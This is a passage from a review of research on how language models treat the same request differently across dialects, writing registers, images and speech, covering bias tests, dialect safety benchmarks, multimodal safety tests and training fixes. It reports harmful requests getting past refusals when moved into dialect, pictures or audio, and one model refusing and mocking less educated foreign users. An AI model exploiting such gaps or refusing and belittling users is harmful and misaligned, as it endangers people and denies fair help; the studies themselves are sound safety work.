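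$$q(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x\mid \text{dialect text}_i)}{P(x\mid \text{standard text}_i)}$$

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.02 after the dialect version and 0.01 after the standard one, that pair contributes 0.69, the natural log of the ratio, to the average. A positive average means the model links the adjective to the dialect.

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on texts in African American English and standard English. The older models linked African American English most strongly to five adjectives, including "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". The models also matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they chose to convict 68.7% of the time if the text was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English. For a defendant guilty of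 murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. Texts with random errors and texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, did not produce the same stereotypes, so a general bias against non-standard writing doesn't explain the result.

These figures show a bias, but they don't measure how often it would change a real verdict, since no court would decide a case on a tweet. Three quarters of the test settings behind the conviction rates used GPT-2 or RoBERTa, both from 2019, although the gap appeared in GPT-4 too.

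Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, where higher is more favorable, the adjectives the models gave when asked openly about African Americans rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. The adjectives they linked to the dialect barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. Larger models also understood the dialect better but were more prejudiced against its speakers.

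### Newer models and German dialects

Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found similar prejudice in ten models, including GPT-5 Mini. They took 350 Wikipedia texts in seven dialects, such as Bavarian and Low German, translated them into standard German with GPT-4o, and had a native speaker correct the translations. They then showed each model both versions of a text, presented as the work of two writers, and asked it, for instance, which writer should apply for work as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker.

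A score of 1 means the model always follows the stereotype, and 0 means it shows no pattern. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on decisions about education, so it followed the stereotype more than 95% of the time. In all 22 cases where a larger and a smaller model from the same family differed significantly in these decisions, the larger one was more biased. The forced choice makes such scores look worse, because a model with a slight but consistent bias scores close to 1, and it can't answer that dialect reveals nothing about ability. A consistent bias is still a problem if an employer uses the model to sort applications.

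Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, reused the American tweets with Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. Ratings of how articulate the two versions seemed differed by 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations, depending on the model. Most gaps grew when a model saw both versions together, by about 52% on average in DeepSeek-V3. That increase matters for ranking job candidates, but less for a chatbot, which normally sees one user at a time.

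Ratings of articulateness are weak evidence of prejudice, because a model may interpret "articulate" as "close to standard English". The models also rated the dialect versions as ruder, which is stronger evidence.

Naming the dialect made the bias worse in most of Bui's comparisons, and in two of Kondapally's three models when the models compared tweets side by side. Hofmann and colleagues had earlier found that models responded much more favorably when prompts named a racial group. The results needn't conflict, because the later prompts named a dialect instead. Developers train models not to insult racial groups, but may not have considered dialects such as Bavarian.

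### What less fluent users get

A matched-guise test shows what a model infers about a speaker, but not whether that speaker gets a worse answer. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) examined the answers in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, with a short autobiography before the questions. The table shows how often Claude refused to answer.

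| User in the autobiography | Questions refused |
|---|---|
| None | 3.61% |
| American, highly educated | 3.32% |
| American, little schooling | 3.01% |
| Foreign, highly educated | 3.77% |
| Foreign, little schooling | 10.9% |

Claude refused to tell one user from a Russian village when ovulation usually occurs, but it told other users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language, including imitations of broken English, in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused foreign users with little schooling no more often than users who gave no autobiography. The effect on refusals therefore appeared in only one model, which is now old, but all three models answered questions about common misconceptions less accurately for less educated users.

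The autobiographies combine a writing style with stated facts about the user. One man writes in broken English that he comes from a "small village in Russia, not much school there", so either his English or his background could have caused the refusals. An Indian astrophysicist's autobiography is in equally broken English, but refusals for highly educated foreign users stayed near normal, so poor English alone probably did little to raise them.

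Poorly written requests can get worse answers. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real Chinese requests for help with writing into English at controlled levels of skill, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models. Each extra point on a four-point scale for a feature such as vocabulary or spelling was associated with an answer that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. The models rarely copied spelling mistakes into their answers, but requests with poorer vocabulary or organization tended to get answers with the same weakness.

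Some of this difference is legitimate. Zhou and colleagues varied how fully the writer develops their ideas, among other features, and a vaguer request can't get as precise an answer. The effect of spelling and punctuation is a clearer sign of unequal treatment, because a request with those mistakes is usually still understandable.

Tone raises the same problem in medicine, where a patient's anxiety may be a symptom. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite descriptions of patients to make the tone more colourful or hesitant, or to change or remove the patient's gender. Physicians and five models decided whether each patient should stay at home, see a doctor or have a test. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original descriptions, but its accuracy fell by 10 points on the colourful ones.

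Gourabathina and colleagues checked whether the rewrites had changed the medical facts by repeating the analysis on cases where most physicians gave the same recommendation for both versions. Averaged over the four kinds of rewrite, accuracy on these cases fell 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B. The physicians' accuracy changed by less than a point. Keeping only cases where most physicians were consistent favors them in this comparison, but it doesn't explain why the models changed their recommendations.

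Politeness has had less attention. Zhou and colleagues cite Yin et al. (2024) and Dobariya and Kumar (2025) on how politeness affects models' performance, which is a different question from whether rude users get more refusals or harsher moral advice. None of the experiments above isolates religious language or youth slang either. A developer could test both, but would need to distinguish conventional religious phrases from statements of belief. "Inshallah" (God willing) in an Arabic message is often just a polite phrase, which Christians use too, and shouldn't change the advice about ageing parents. If the user writes "My faith says I must take them in", the advice should take that belief into account.

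### Refusals in Arabic dialects

Arabic speakers write formal texts in Modern Standard Arabic but chat in regional dialects, so a safety test in the standard language can miss how they write day to day. In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) put 8,270 harmful prompts into standard Arabic and five dialects. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers from each of three Arabic models, with 11 kinds of harm weighted equally and borderline answers counted as unsafe.

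| Model | Standard | Saudi | Moroccan | Syrian | Lebanese | Egyptian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 7.4 | 6.2 | 8.3 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Fanar 2 | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 13.6 | 12.9 |
| Karnak 1 | 21.5 | 24.1 | 25.9 | 25.7 | 26.6 | 24.8 |

Karnak gave unsafe answers more often in every dialect than in standard Arabic, by 3.9 points on average. Fanar's rate rose by 1.5 points, and ALLaM's average change was too small to distinguish from zero. Choosing a safer model would help users far more than removing the effect of dialect. But the averages can hide large changes in one kind of harm. The share of ALLaM's answers about intellectual property that were unsafe rose from 22.9% in standard Arabic to 40.4% in Moroccan Arabic.

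These comparisons depend on the translations and on the judge. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the dialect versions, and native speakers checked only 120 Egyptian ones, so nobody has confirmed that the prompts are equally natural and harmful in Lebanese, the dialect on which Karnak did worst. The choice of judge made an even bigger difference. Across all six varieties, one safety classifier flagged 19.8% of Karnak's answers, counting borderline ones, and another flagged 0.8%. The second caught only 6.7% of the answers that people had labelled unsafe, so Abdelnasser and colleagues rightly give it little weight. All the prompts are harmful, so the results don't measure over-refusal.

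Some widely used models do better. *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026) reports unsafe-answer rates between 0.2% and 4.6% for seven models on 500 harmful dialect prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-plus gave four unsafe answers between them. However, the judge disagreed with a human on 22% of the sampled answers, which makes small differences between the models unreliable.

### Writing register variants

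A developer can make register variants with rules, a language model or native writers. Rules suit features with clear markers, such as Korean verb endings, which show how formally the speaker is addressing someone. Language models often confuse two of the polite levels, but *LoCar* (2026) found that adding a simple check of the endings raised a judge model's agreement with people from 0.69 to 0.94. Rules are much less useful for slang, which changes quickly and depends on more than single words.

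Language models can rewrite text easily, but they tend to shift it toward the standard variety. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (Wu, Emami and colleagues, 2026) found that six models favored standard English when continuing a text that began in African American English. Phrases with a double negative, such as "ain't nobody", triggered this in every model. Such a model will probably write dialect variants that are too close to the standard. Wu and colleagues avoided part of the problem by translating 17,479 real dialect tweets into standard English. Even then, three native speakers put agreement in meaning at 83.0%, so some pairs probably don't match, and a final test still needs native writers.

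A rewrite can also add or remove facts, as in these versions of the two requests about messages.

| Rewrite | What it changes | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| "yo how do i get my deleted texts back" | Only the style | Help as before |
| "got my phone back from my teacher n my texts r gone, how do i get em back" | The user is probably a child | Help, in simpler words |
| "need my deleted texts back so i can ruin my ex" | The user wants to hurt someone | Be more careful, and perhaps ask what they plan to do |
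| "i lowkey wanna read my bf's texts" | The secrecy may be gone | Ask, or talk about why they want to |

Only the first rewrite is a matched variant. The second and third add an age and a motive, so a different answer may be right. The fourth replaces "secretly" with "lowkey", which can mean "secretly" but often just means "sort of". In that second sense, the partner may know about the reading, or the user may only be admitting that they want to do it.

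Honorifics can imply a different relationship between writer and reader even when the stated facts stay the same. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) describes how business Japanese depends on the ranks of the writer and the reader. If a developer rewrites a casual email in honorific language, the recipient may seem to be a boss rather than a colleague, and advice on how bluntly to complain should change accordingly.

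To catch such changes, the developer can show each version to different people and ask what the writer wants and why, roughly how old the writer is, and whether anyone is in danger. The answers should match across versions. The readers should use the dialect themselves and point to the words behind each answer, because outsiders may share the prejudices the test is meant to detect. It also helps to ask experts what the right response is, as Gourabathina and colleagues did, though they acknowledge that two versions can get the same recommendation and still differ in ways that matter.

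### Training against register effects

Kondapally and colleagues tried to train dialect bias out of Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded the scores the model gave each standard tweet, then fine-tuned it to give the same scores to both that tweet and its dialect version, much like the output matching in consistency training. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap between the two versions' scores narrowed for about half of the traits, including laziness, and widened for others, including aggression and rudeness. Results were also mixed when it compared tweets side by side. The paper is inconsistent about some traits, listing intelligence among the improvements in one place and among the losses in another. Instructing the model to be fair sometimes worked better than training, but was less reliable.

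Even a clear success would have shown only that the model rates tweets more equally. It might still give condescending answers to someone who asks for help in dialect, so a developer would have to test its answers as well as its ratings.

Wu and colleagues tried activation steering, which adds a dialect direction to the model's activations without any training. It reduced the preference for standard English 5 to 20 times as much as prompting did, without harming the model's standard English. They tested how the model continues a text, so the result doesn't show whether steering would make refusals or advice more equal across dialects.

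The closest training experiment for refusals is the preference training on Singlish in *Safe at the Margins*. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) studies supervised fine-tuning and DPO for refusals in Arabic, and a developer could add matched dialect prompts to such training. Consistency training and self-distillation are also plausible, and should be easier to apply to slang than to translations. The training data would need harmless requests in the same slang, and contrast pairs that keep the slang but change the user's stated age or motive.

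## Images, speech and their combinations

Sometimes a picture or recording carries a request that could have been typed with the same meaning. The snooping request, for example, can arrive as a screenshot with the typed words "please answer this", or as a voice note, and the model should judge it exactly as it judges the typed version.

In other cases, the meaning depends on the text and image together. Suppose someone types "How do I open this without the code?" and attaches a photo. If the photo shows an old phone in a drawer, the question is probably harmless. If it shows a phone on the bedside table of someone who is asleep, the user is asking for help snooping, although neither the words nor the picture would be objectionable alone.

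When the same request is moved from text into an image or speech, the model's answer to the typed version can serve as the training target for the other versions. This doesn't work if the request's meaning depends on a combination, such as text with an image, because the typed words alone mean something different.

### The same request in 24 forms

Tools that convert text prompts into image prompts provided early evidence of how models respond when a request's meaning moves from text into an image. *Text2VLM* (2025) reports that LLaVA and VILA models refused harmful requests, especially medical ones, less often after this conversion.

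*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026; first posted in August 2025) is a much wider test. It presents each of 972 harmful requests in 24 forms, for a total of 23,328 prompts. Four forms use one channel (text, image, video or audio). Eight pair text with a picture, a video or a recording, and twelve combine text, speech and a picture or video. The pictures show the harmful thing, spell out its name, or both. Some recordings have added noise.

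Before scoring an answer, Pan and colleagues asked the model to describe the input, and they counted only inputs it had understood. This keeps misreadings from passing as safe behaviour. They then calculated a safety score S for each form and a consistency score C across all of them:

$$S=\frac{(1-A)(1+\lambda R)}{1+\lambda},\qquad C=e^{-5\sigma}$$

A is the share of understood prompts that got a harmful answer, R is the share the model refused, and λ is 0.5. S is 0.69 when A is 20% and R is 60%. σ is the standard deviation of S across the 24 forms. Consistency is 0.78 when σ is 0.05 and 0.37 when σ is 0.2.

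The table shows the average unsafe-answer rate for five of the eleven models, in percent, and their consistency scores.

| Model | One channel | Two channels | Three channels | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3 | 9.3 | 11.3 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8 | 19.8 | 27.5 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2 | 21.5 | 24.2 | 0.62 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.6 | 47.3 | 60.2 | 0.45 |
| Unified-IO 2 | 60.3 | 57.8 | 64.9 | 0.83 |

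Unified-IO 2 is the most consistent model because it is unsafe in every form. The consistency score is based on averages, so it can't show whether the same requests fail in each form. Pan and colleagues give Gemini 3 Pro a safety score of 0.75 on three channels, but applying their formula to the published rates gives about 0.64, so its consistency score may be wrong too.

Speech alone causes fewer problems than these combinations. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight versions of speech models the same harmful requests as recordings and, where the model accepted text, in writing. Without jailbreaks, every open model and GPT-4o-Audio refused more than 91% of the requests. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% in English text and 92.1% in clean recordings. These results may differ from Pan's because the recordings contain the whole request. In many of Pan's prompts, a typed instruction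 refers to something harmful in the picture or the recording, so the model has to connect the two.

Other safeguards were weaker for speech. Wang and colleagues tested requests to repeat, format, check or save a secret such as an account number. Gemini 3 Pro disclosed the secret in 23.9% of typed requests and 77.7% of clean recordings. Their standard is strict, because someone who dictates their own account number may reasonably want to hear it read back. But a model should treat the same request the same way whether it is typed or spoken.

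*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) describes a similar paired test with 1,400 unsafe prompts. The test also checks comprehension first, and it counts a warning followed by usable instructions as an unsafe answer.

### Safety training on one combination of channels

If a model answers harmful requests presented as images, its developer has to decide whether more safety training in text will help. Pan and colleagues trained MiniCPM-o 2.6 on four existing safety datasets, two with only text and two with images and text. The table gives the percentage of answers that were unsafe after training. The test images contain written words, and the test speech is synthetic.

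| Training data | Text | Image and text | Speech and text | Image, speech and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 62.3 | 49.8 | 61.3 |
| HH-Harmless (text) | 5.7 | 40.5 | 26.8 | 40.1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (text) | 7.8 | 50.4 | 36.5 | 51.8 |
| VLGuard (images and text) | 5.6 | 13.6 | 16.9 | 25.2 |
| SPA-VL (images and text) | 5.7 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 20.1 |

To compare columns that start from different levels, Pan and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement in the safety score each dataset achieved:

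$$\text{recovered}=\frac{S_{\text{after}}-S_{\text{before}}}{1-S_{\text{before}}}$$

Each dataset worked best on the combination of modalities it was made for. HH-Harmless recovered 48% of the gap on text but 25% on images with text. VLGuard recovered 69% on images with text and 51% when speech was added. Pan and colleagues call this the diagonal effect.

Training on the image-text datasets worked about as well on plain text as training on the better text dataset, and much better on all other kinds of input, including speech, which the image-text datasets don't contain. Part of this advantage may come from differences in content or training method, since training on VLGuard used supervised fine-tuning and training on the others used DPO. The experiment also covers only one model and doesn't show how many harmless requests the trained versions refused.

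An obvious remedy for the diagonal effect is to convert the training data. Pan and colleagues converted HH-Harmless and VLGuard into four forms each (text, image with text, speech with text, and all three) and trained a separate copy of the model on each of the eight sets. Training on the matching form worked only slightly better than training on the original data, and it closed the smallest share of the gap for prompts that combined all three. They conclude that such prompts are inherently harder, so the same amount of data achieves less. The result also weakens their explanation of the diagonal effect, because matching data should have helped a lot if the mismatch in form were the main problem. The quality or content of the examples may matter more.

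In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) found better transfer, but for a separate classifier that labels content as safe or unsafe rather than for a chat model. They trained the classifier on three of four channels at a time and tested it on the fourth. The table gives F-scores out of 100.

| Channel tested | Included in safety training | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Image | 78.3 | 76.8 |
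| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 |

Leaving a channel out of training lowered scores by 1.7 points on average. (The paper's averages, 81.8 and 79.4, omit the audio row.) Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, one of the two models that OmniGuard builds on, scored only 56.3 on images before this training, so learning from the other channels probably helped a lot.

The transfer is limited as evidence because the underlying models had already learned to process all four channels and lacked only the safety examples. One of the audio tests also consists of text prompts that a speech program read aloud, so it tests the same meaning in a different channel. A classifier only has to recognise harm, whereas a chat model also has to change its answer, which may be why OmniGuard lost so little and MiniCPM-o lost so much.

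Closer alignment between modalities can both help and harm safety. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Alignment Curse* that it carries weaknesses as well as safeguards from text to audio.

### Harm that appears only in the combination

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *CSR-Bench* that models can pass many image safety tests without combining the text and image, because the danger is often explicit in one of them. They cite Google's safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, which gives the model very high scores on standard tests. On their own set of 1,087 risky pairs, where the harm depends on the text and image together, the model responded safely to 66.6%.

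Liu and colleagues also found a way to make a text version of a combined meaning. They had a Gemini model rewrite each picture and question as one sentence that states both. For the photo of the bedside table, the sentence could be "How do I open the phone of someone who is asleep next to me without the code?" The difference score compares the two versions:

$$\Delta=S(\text{image and text})-S(\text{one sentence})$$

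S is the share of answers that handle the request properly, which means refusing risky requests, answering benign ones, and declining to judge people by their looks. A negative Δ means the model does worse when it has to combine the picture and the words itself. The table gives Δ in percentage points for five of the 13 models with published scores, and the average for all 13.

| Model | Risky requests | Benign requests | Judging by looks |
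|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −8.3 | −13.5 | −29.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.2 | −6.5 | −13.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with reasoning | −7.5 | −9.0 | −34.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | −11.6 | −3.5 | +12.4 |
| MiniCPM 4.5 | +4.7 | −8.7 | −4.0 |
| Average of 13 models | −6.8 | −8.1 | −12.2 |

Liu and colleagues write that models did consistently worse with images, but four of the 39 scores are positive. On average, the models responded less safely to risky requests when images were included, and they also refused more benign ones. A general shift towards caution or compliance would have improved one of these scores, so the models were evidently worse at telling the two kinds of request apart.

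The score doesn't show why a model fails. Because the rewritten sentence already states what is in the picture and how it relates to the question, a poor Δ could mean that the model didn't recognize the sleeping person, that it didn't connect them with the phone, or that it made the connection and helped anyway. A comprehension check like Pan's would distinguish the first case from the other two.

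Gemini 2.5 Flash handled only about 63% of the risky one-sentence versions safely, compared with 55% of the pairs. If a developer used its answers to these sentences as unfiltered targets for consistency training, more than a third of the targets would be unsafe.

A model that scores high on risky requests may also answer fewer benign ones. Qwen3-VL-8B was the safest model on the image-text pairs, at 70.3%, but it answered only 63.1% of the benign ones. Gemini 3 Pro was slightly less safe but answered 93.4% of them.

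### Transferring the reaction to harmful text

In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) study requests whose text is harmless until a picture gives it a harmful meaning. They call models' failures on these requests cross-modal safety drift. In their pilot test, Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely to 98.3% of requests with explicitly harmful text, but to 53.3% of requests where the harm depended on the picture.

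A review of 200 of the model's failures found that 37% of the answers ignored the dangerous detail in the picture. In the other 63%, the model responded to the detail but didn't treat it as a reason for caution. For instance, when asked about swapping parts of "this mechanical item", it identified the item as a firearm and then gave advice.

This suggested that the model already had a suitable reaction but the picture did not trigger it. Xiao and colleagues tried to supply it using the model's own response to harmful text.

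1. They averaged the model's activations over requests with harmful text that it refused, and over image-text requests that it wrongly answered. Subtracting the second average from the first gave a direction v for each layer and token position.
2. They added each direction to the activations and measured how much the tendency to refuse rose on risky image-text requests (Δ_risky) and on ordinary questions about pictures (Δ_benign). They kept the direction with the largest difference, Δ_risky − Δ_benign. It came from just before the layers that produce refusals.
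3. They adjusted this direction by training while the model itself stayed frozen. The training preserved the direction's effect on risky requests and reduced its effect on the ordinary ones.

The method averages over groups of prompts, so it avoids the main difficulty of activation matching, the need for tokens that two prompts share. Training took about 30 minutes on four GPUs and used 300 risky requests and 217 ordinary ones. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers before and after training.

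| Test | Text | Image | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIUO | Harmless | Harmless | 46.7 → 19.8 | 68.9 → 23.4 |
| MM-SafetyBench | Harmless | Unsafe | 43.1 → 23.1 | 68.7 → 20.1 |
| FigStep | Harmless | Unsafe writing | 28.6 → 8.2 | 31.8 → 1.0 |
| HoliSafe | Harmless | Unsafe | 92.5 → 64.5 | 96.7 → 64.6 |
| HoliSafe | Unsafe | Harmless | 33.3 → 8.0 | 52.2 → 16.5 |

These are large improvements for a method that changes no weights, but nearly two-thirds of the answers in the fourth row are still unsafe. The last row shows that Qwen3-VL-8B is far from perfect even when the text is openly harmful, so the 98.3% in the pilot depends on the choice of prompts. Results were even better on another test, VLSBench, where Qwen's unsafe answers fell from 34.1% to 1.5%, but this is weaker evidence because the risky training requests came from the same collection.

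The model achieved this without refusing everything. On SIUO, the share of Qwen's answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, and its scores on general image tests barely changed. One of those tests, MM-Vet, had supplied the ordinary questions for training, so its result is also weak evidence. None of these tests includes harmless questions about alarming pictures, such as how to sharpen the kitchen knife in a photo. A direction that makes the model react to danger in images could easily make it refuse such questions, and a developer should test for that before using the direction.

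### Preference data in which the picture decides

An alternative is to train on examples where only the picture determines the right answer. Most image-text safety data is poorly suited to this. *ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had a model rate the safety of questions from existing datasets on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 to 3 is unsafe. Questions from SPA-VL averaged 2.8 without their pictures and 3.0 with them, while those from Safe RLHF-V averaged 2.0 without and 2.2 with. The text alone usually reveals the danger, so a model could learn from such data without using the pictures.

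Wu and colleagues built 10,115 pairs in which the question stays the same but a different picture reverses the judgement. An open model wrote questions that sound harmless alone, and an image editor then changed the picture. Half-finished edits or odd textures could reveal the right answer, so the researchers made some dangerous pictures safe and some safe pictures dangerous. Three judge models voted on every version. The questions' average score was 3.8 alone, 4.3 with the safe picture and 2.5 with the dangerous one. Together with 32,871 other prompts, the dataset has 53,101 examples, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

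The training loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta[r(y^+;m,q)-r(y^-;m,q)]\big)-\log\sigma\big(\beta[r(y;m,q)-r(y;m',q)]\big)$$

The first part is ordinary DPO for a question q and picture m, where y⁺ and y⁻ are the better and worse answers and r is the logarithm of the ratio ρ. The second part keeps y, the preferred answer for m, but changes the picture to m′. For "How do I open this without the code?", y could be a refusal, m the bedside table and m′ the drawer. If training makes the refusal more likely by the same factor with both pictures, the second part stays at 0.69. It falls only if the factor is larger with the bedside table than with the drawer. This is the image version of the contrast pairs suggested for consistency training.

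Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned three models on part of their data, then compared five preference datasets for a second stage of training. The table shows the average percentage of safe answers across eight tests.

| Second-stage data | Qwen2-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 71.5 | 80.8 | 92.0 |
| First stage only | 87.1 | 89.0 | 90.5 |
| RLHF-V | 87.2 | 89.4 | 90.2 |
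| MM-RLHF | 95.5 | 93.9 | 93.0 |
| SPA-VL | 93.8 | 94.6 | 95.3 |
| Safe RLHF-V | 93.7 | 96.1 | 94.8 |
| ContraSafe-VL | 96.9 | 96.9 | 96.4 |

The dataset leads the next-best one by about one point. The reduction in unnecessary refusals is a stronger argument for the pairs. Qwen2-VL-7B balanced safety and over-refusal less well when it was trained without the pairs, or with a random crop of the original in place of the contrasting picture. With the full dataset, it refused 6.3% of harmless requests involving sensitive pictures, down from a peak of 8.9% with 20,000 examples, so adding more data eventually helped with both safety and over-refusal.

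Two of the three models that voted on the training labels also judged the results, one for safety and one for refusals. The trained models may have partly learned these judges' preferences. Human labels on a sample of answers would show how much.

Example answers that include reasoning about the danger can discourage stock refusals, as can a contrast in the pictures. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) describes MIS, a dataset with such answers and several images per prompt.

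According to the survey *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), image-text preference data covers safety, while preference data for audio and speech generation concentrates on qualities such as naturalness and intelligibility. For example, *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a model to answer in natural spoken Japanese instead of a written style. Its rating scale penalizes needless refusals, but the training is not meant to teach values. *SARSteer* (2025) includes a set of harmful and harmless spoken questions with nearly the same wording, which is the closest speech equivalent to the snooping request and its benign counterpart.

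### What a voice may change

A recording of a spoken request also contains evidence about the speaker and the surroundings. A developer has to decide which of this evidence may affect the answer. The principle for legitimate variation applies here too, including its caution about weak evidence.

| Cue | What it may change | What it should not change |
|---|---|---|
| Accent | The model may ask the speaker to repeat an unclear word | Trust, respect or the quality of help |
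| Apparent gender | The model may ask, if sex affects the answer, as it can in medicine | Judgements about ability or character |
| A child's voice | Simpler words, and advice to involve an adult in something dangerous | Help with ordinary questions |
| Anger or distress | A calmer opening, an offer of support | Refusal of a harmful request |
| Slurred speech | A warning before driving or using dangerous tools | Help with everything else |
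| Other people within earshot | A warning before the model says something private aloud | Help once the user confirms |

Slurred speech shows why the second column mostly adds things. It can be a sign of drunkenness, a stroke or a lasting disability. A model that withheld help from everyone who slurred would fail many disabled people. Wang and colleagues treat withholding and redirecting as the expected response to slurred speech in their tests, though their scoring also gives credit to a model that warns the user and then answers.

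A speaker's emotion can weaken a model's refusals. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) tested harmful spoken requests that varied in emotion but kept the same words and speaker characteristics. Some emotions led to far more unsafe answers than others, and moderate intensity was often riskier than strong emotion. A jealous user who asks how to read a partner's messages may deserve sympathy, but the model should still refuse. If a user asks the question about ageing parents in a sad voice, the model could begin more gently, but it should weigh duty against independence as it would for any other speaker.

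*Acoustic-based Gender Differentiation in Speech-aware Language Models* (2025) found that models gave male-oriented answers when neutral ones were appropriate, and neutral answers when the speaker's gender was relevant. The models gave male-oriented answers to female voices too, so the bias may not come from the voice itself.

Wang and colleagues tested fairness by having two speakers read the same first-person script, for example about their qualifications for a job, and asking the model to choose between them. The right response is to treat them as equal or decline to choose. On English questions about competence, Gemini 3 Pro did so in 69.3% of cases when typed text stated the difference between the candidates, in 53.2% when a recording stated it, and in 4.0% when only the voices differed. The forced choice partly explains the low voice-only rate, but offering a neutral option raised the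 average for voice-only comparisons only from 2.8% to 14.3%.

The language of the question affected choices even when the recordings were identical. In comparisons of calm and emotional speakers, Gemini 3 Pro's choices leaned towards the stereotype in English (+35.8 on a scale from −100 to 100) and against it in Chinese (−41.4). A developer who corrects voice bias only in English could therefore leave a different bias in Chinese.

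### Hearing a cue without acting on it

A speech model that ignores a child's voice may have failed to detect it. To check, Wang and colleagues asked each model directly whether the speaker was a child or an adult. They also ran the same request with the cue written out, as in "The speaker is a child". Every request was reasonable for an adult in a quiet room, such as asking how to use a power drill. The table gives the results for Gemini 3 Pro, in percent. The last two columns show how often it mentioned the cue and then gave a warning or declined.

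| Cue | Recognised when asked | Acted on in audio | Acted on in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child speaking | 83.1 | 39.5 | 85.0 |
| Child in the background | 84.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 |
| Slurred speech | 92.5 | 76.1 | 92.0 |
| Angry speech | 64.3 | 16.3 | 32.0 |

For the two cues about children, the model usually detected the child and had usually learned the right response, but often didn't give it. The gap was wider for Qwen3-Omni without reasoning, which recognised a child's voice 90% of the time but acted on it 0.5% of the time. These failures are missed triggers, like most of the image failures that Xiao and colleagues examined. Writing the cue out helped much less for anger, so the model seems not to have learned to calm the user first. Some weaker open models often didn't detect the child at all.

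The models achieved these results after a general reminder that the speaker, the tone and the background might matter, and they would probably do worse without it. On the other hand, the scoring gives no credit for a response that adapts sensibly to a cue without mentioning it, such as by using simpler words.

Most of the recordings were synthetic, which lets researchers change one feature of a voice and keep the rest. To check whether using synthetic speech affected the results, Wang and colleagues had three adults record the same scripts for some of the tests. The average share of appropriate responses differed by at most 3.2 points between human and synthetic speech, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The comparison didn't cover children's voices, slurring or accents. Listeners confirmed only that these cues were audible, and real voices may be harder for a model to interpret.

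Models may also handle accents less well than the results suggest. Wang and colleagues discarded any synthetic clip in which a speech recogniser got more than 5% of the words wrong. This removed 9.2% of clips in African English and 6.8% in Indian English, compared with 1.4% to 5.3% across the Chinese varieties. The filter makes it easier to attribute a failure to the model's judgement, but it excludes recordings that a real assistant would be most likely to misunderstand. A developer should test those separately and record whether the model guesses or asks the speaker to repeat the request.

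Training could use the same pairs as the tests. For cues that shouldn't matter, such as accent, the developer can train the model to answer the recording as it answers the typed request. For a child's voice, a better target is the model's answer to the typed request with "The speaker is a child" added, because Gemini 3 Pro usually responded well to that version. Nobody in these studies has tried this, and the training would need to include harmless questions in children's voices so that the model doesn't learn to send every child to an adult. The test could follow the design of *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which uses 290 paired requests and compares child and adult voices of the same sex to separate the effect of age from that of gender.

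The developer should then repeat the ordinary safety tests in text and speech, because *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) shows that training on even harmless recordings can weaken refusals.
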